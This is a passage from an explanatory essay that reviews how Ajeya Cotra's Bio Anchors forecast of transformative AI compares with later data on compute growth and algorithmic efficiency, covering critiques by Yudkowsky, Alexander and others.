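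Alexander traces the error to one part of the model. A 2025 review by John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, had expected "effective compute" (the amount of computing combined with the efficiency of the methods) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's figures show 10.7-fold growth. Spending and hardware prices were close to the forecast, but methods improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Alexander says the model had to cover twelve powers of ten. That takes about 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the measured rate. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

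Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this number. She based it mainly on a study which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, then assumed slower progress for harder tasks. Later research found that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, because there is more left to discover. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already called this forecast weak. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, had objected that the model used fixed numbers for such rates when it should have used ranges.

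These results support Cotra's view that more computing power would keep producing better models, and that people could measure and extrapolate the progress. They count against Yudkowsky's guess about the limits of the GPT design, since models have gone well beyond GPT-4, although changes in how developers train models make this weaker evidence. But he was right that the estimate was too late and that the growth of knowledge was the hardest thing to forecast. Some of his scepticism about the brain as a standard has also held up. He thought the brain's software was less than 1% efficient, and Karnofsky wouldn't have bet on AI that was much more than a hundred times as efficient as the brain. DeepSeek's R1 writes at the speed of speech with far less than a hundredth of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, although it does only part of what a brain does.

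They still disagree about whether the change of method that Yudkowsky expected has happened. Reasoning models, which developers introduced in 2024, give better answers when they use more computing to work on a problem. Alexander thinks this changed the trend too little to count. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to him, says it is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant, because it altered how ability grows with computing. One commenter there answers that the change gave roughly two years of progress almost free, but that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. It is hard to decide who is right because nobody agreed in 2021 on how big a change would have to be to count.

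Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model needs in training. Alexander confuses this with the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. He thinks progress has also ruled out the short horizon, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and they haven't transformed the economy. But a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now do programming tasks that take people hours is evidence that short examples can teach longer tasks than Cotra's long-horizon anchor implies.

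The anchors affect the date less than either side suggested. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. According to the reply to him, this is not reassuring, because a method that produces a figure from the world's nematodes may be unreliable elsewhere too. But fast growth does reduce how far an error in the starting point shifts the date. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a brain mark that is ten times too high makes the training estimate a hundred times too high and the date about two years late. At the 3.6-fold rate that Cotra expected, the same error makes the date about three and a half years late, and an error spanning Carlsmith's whole range shifts it by more than fourteen years.
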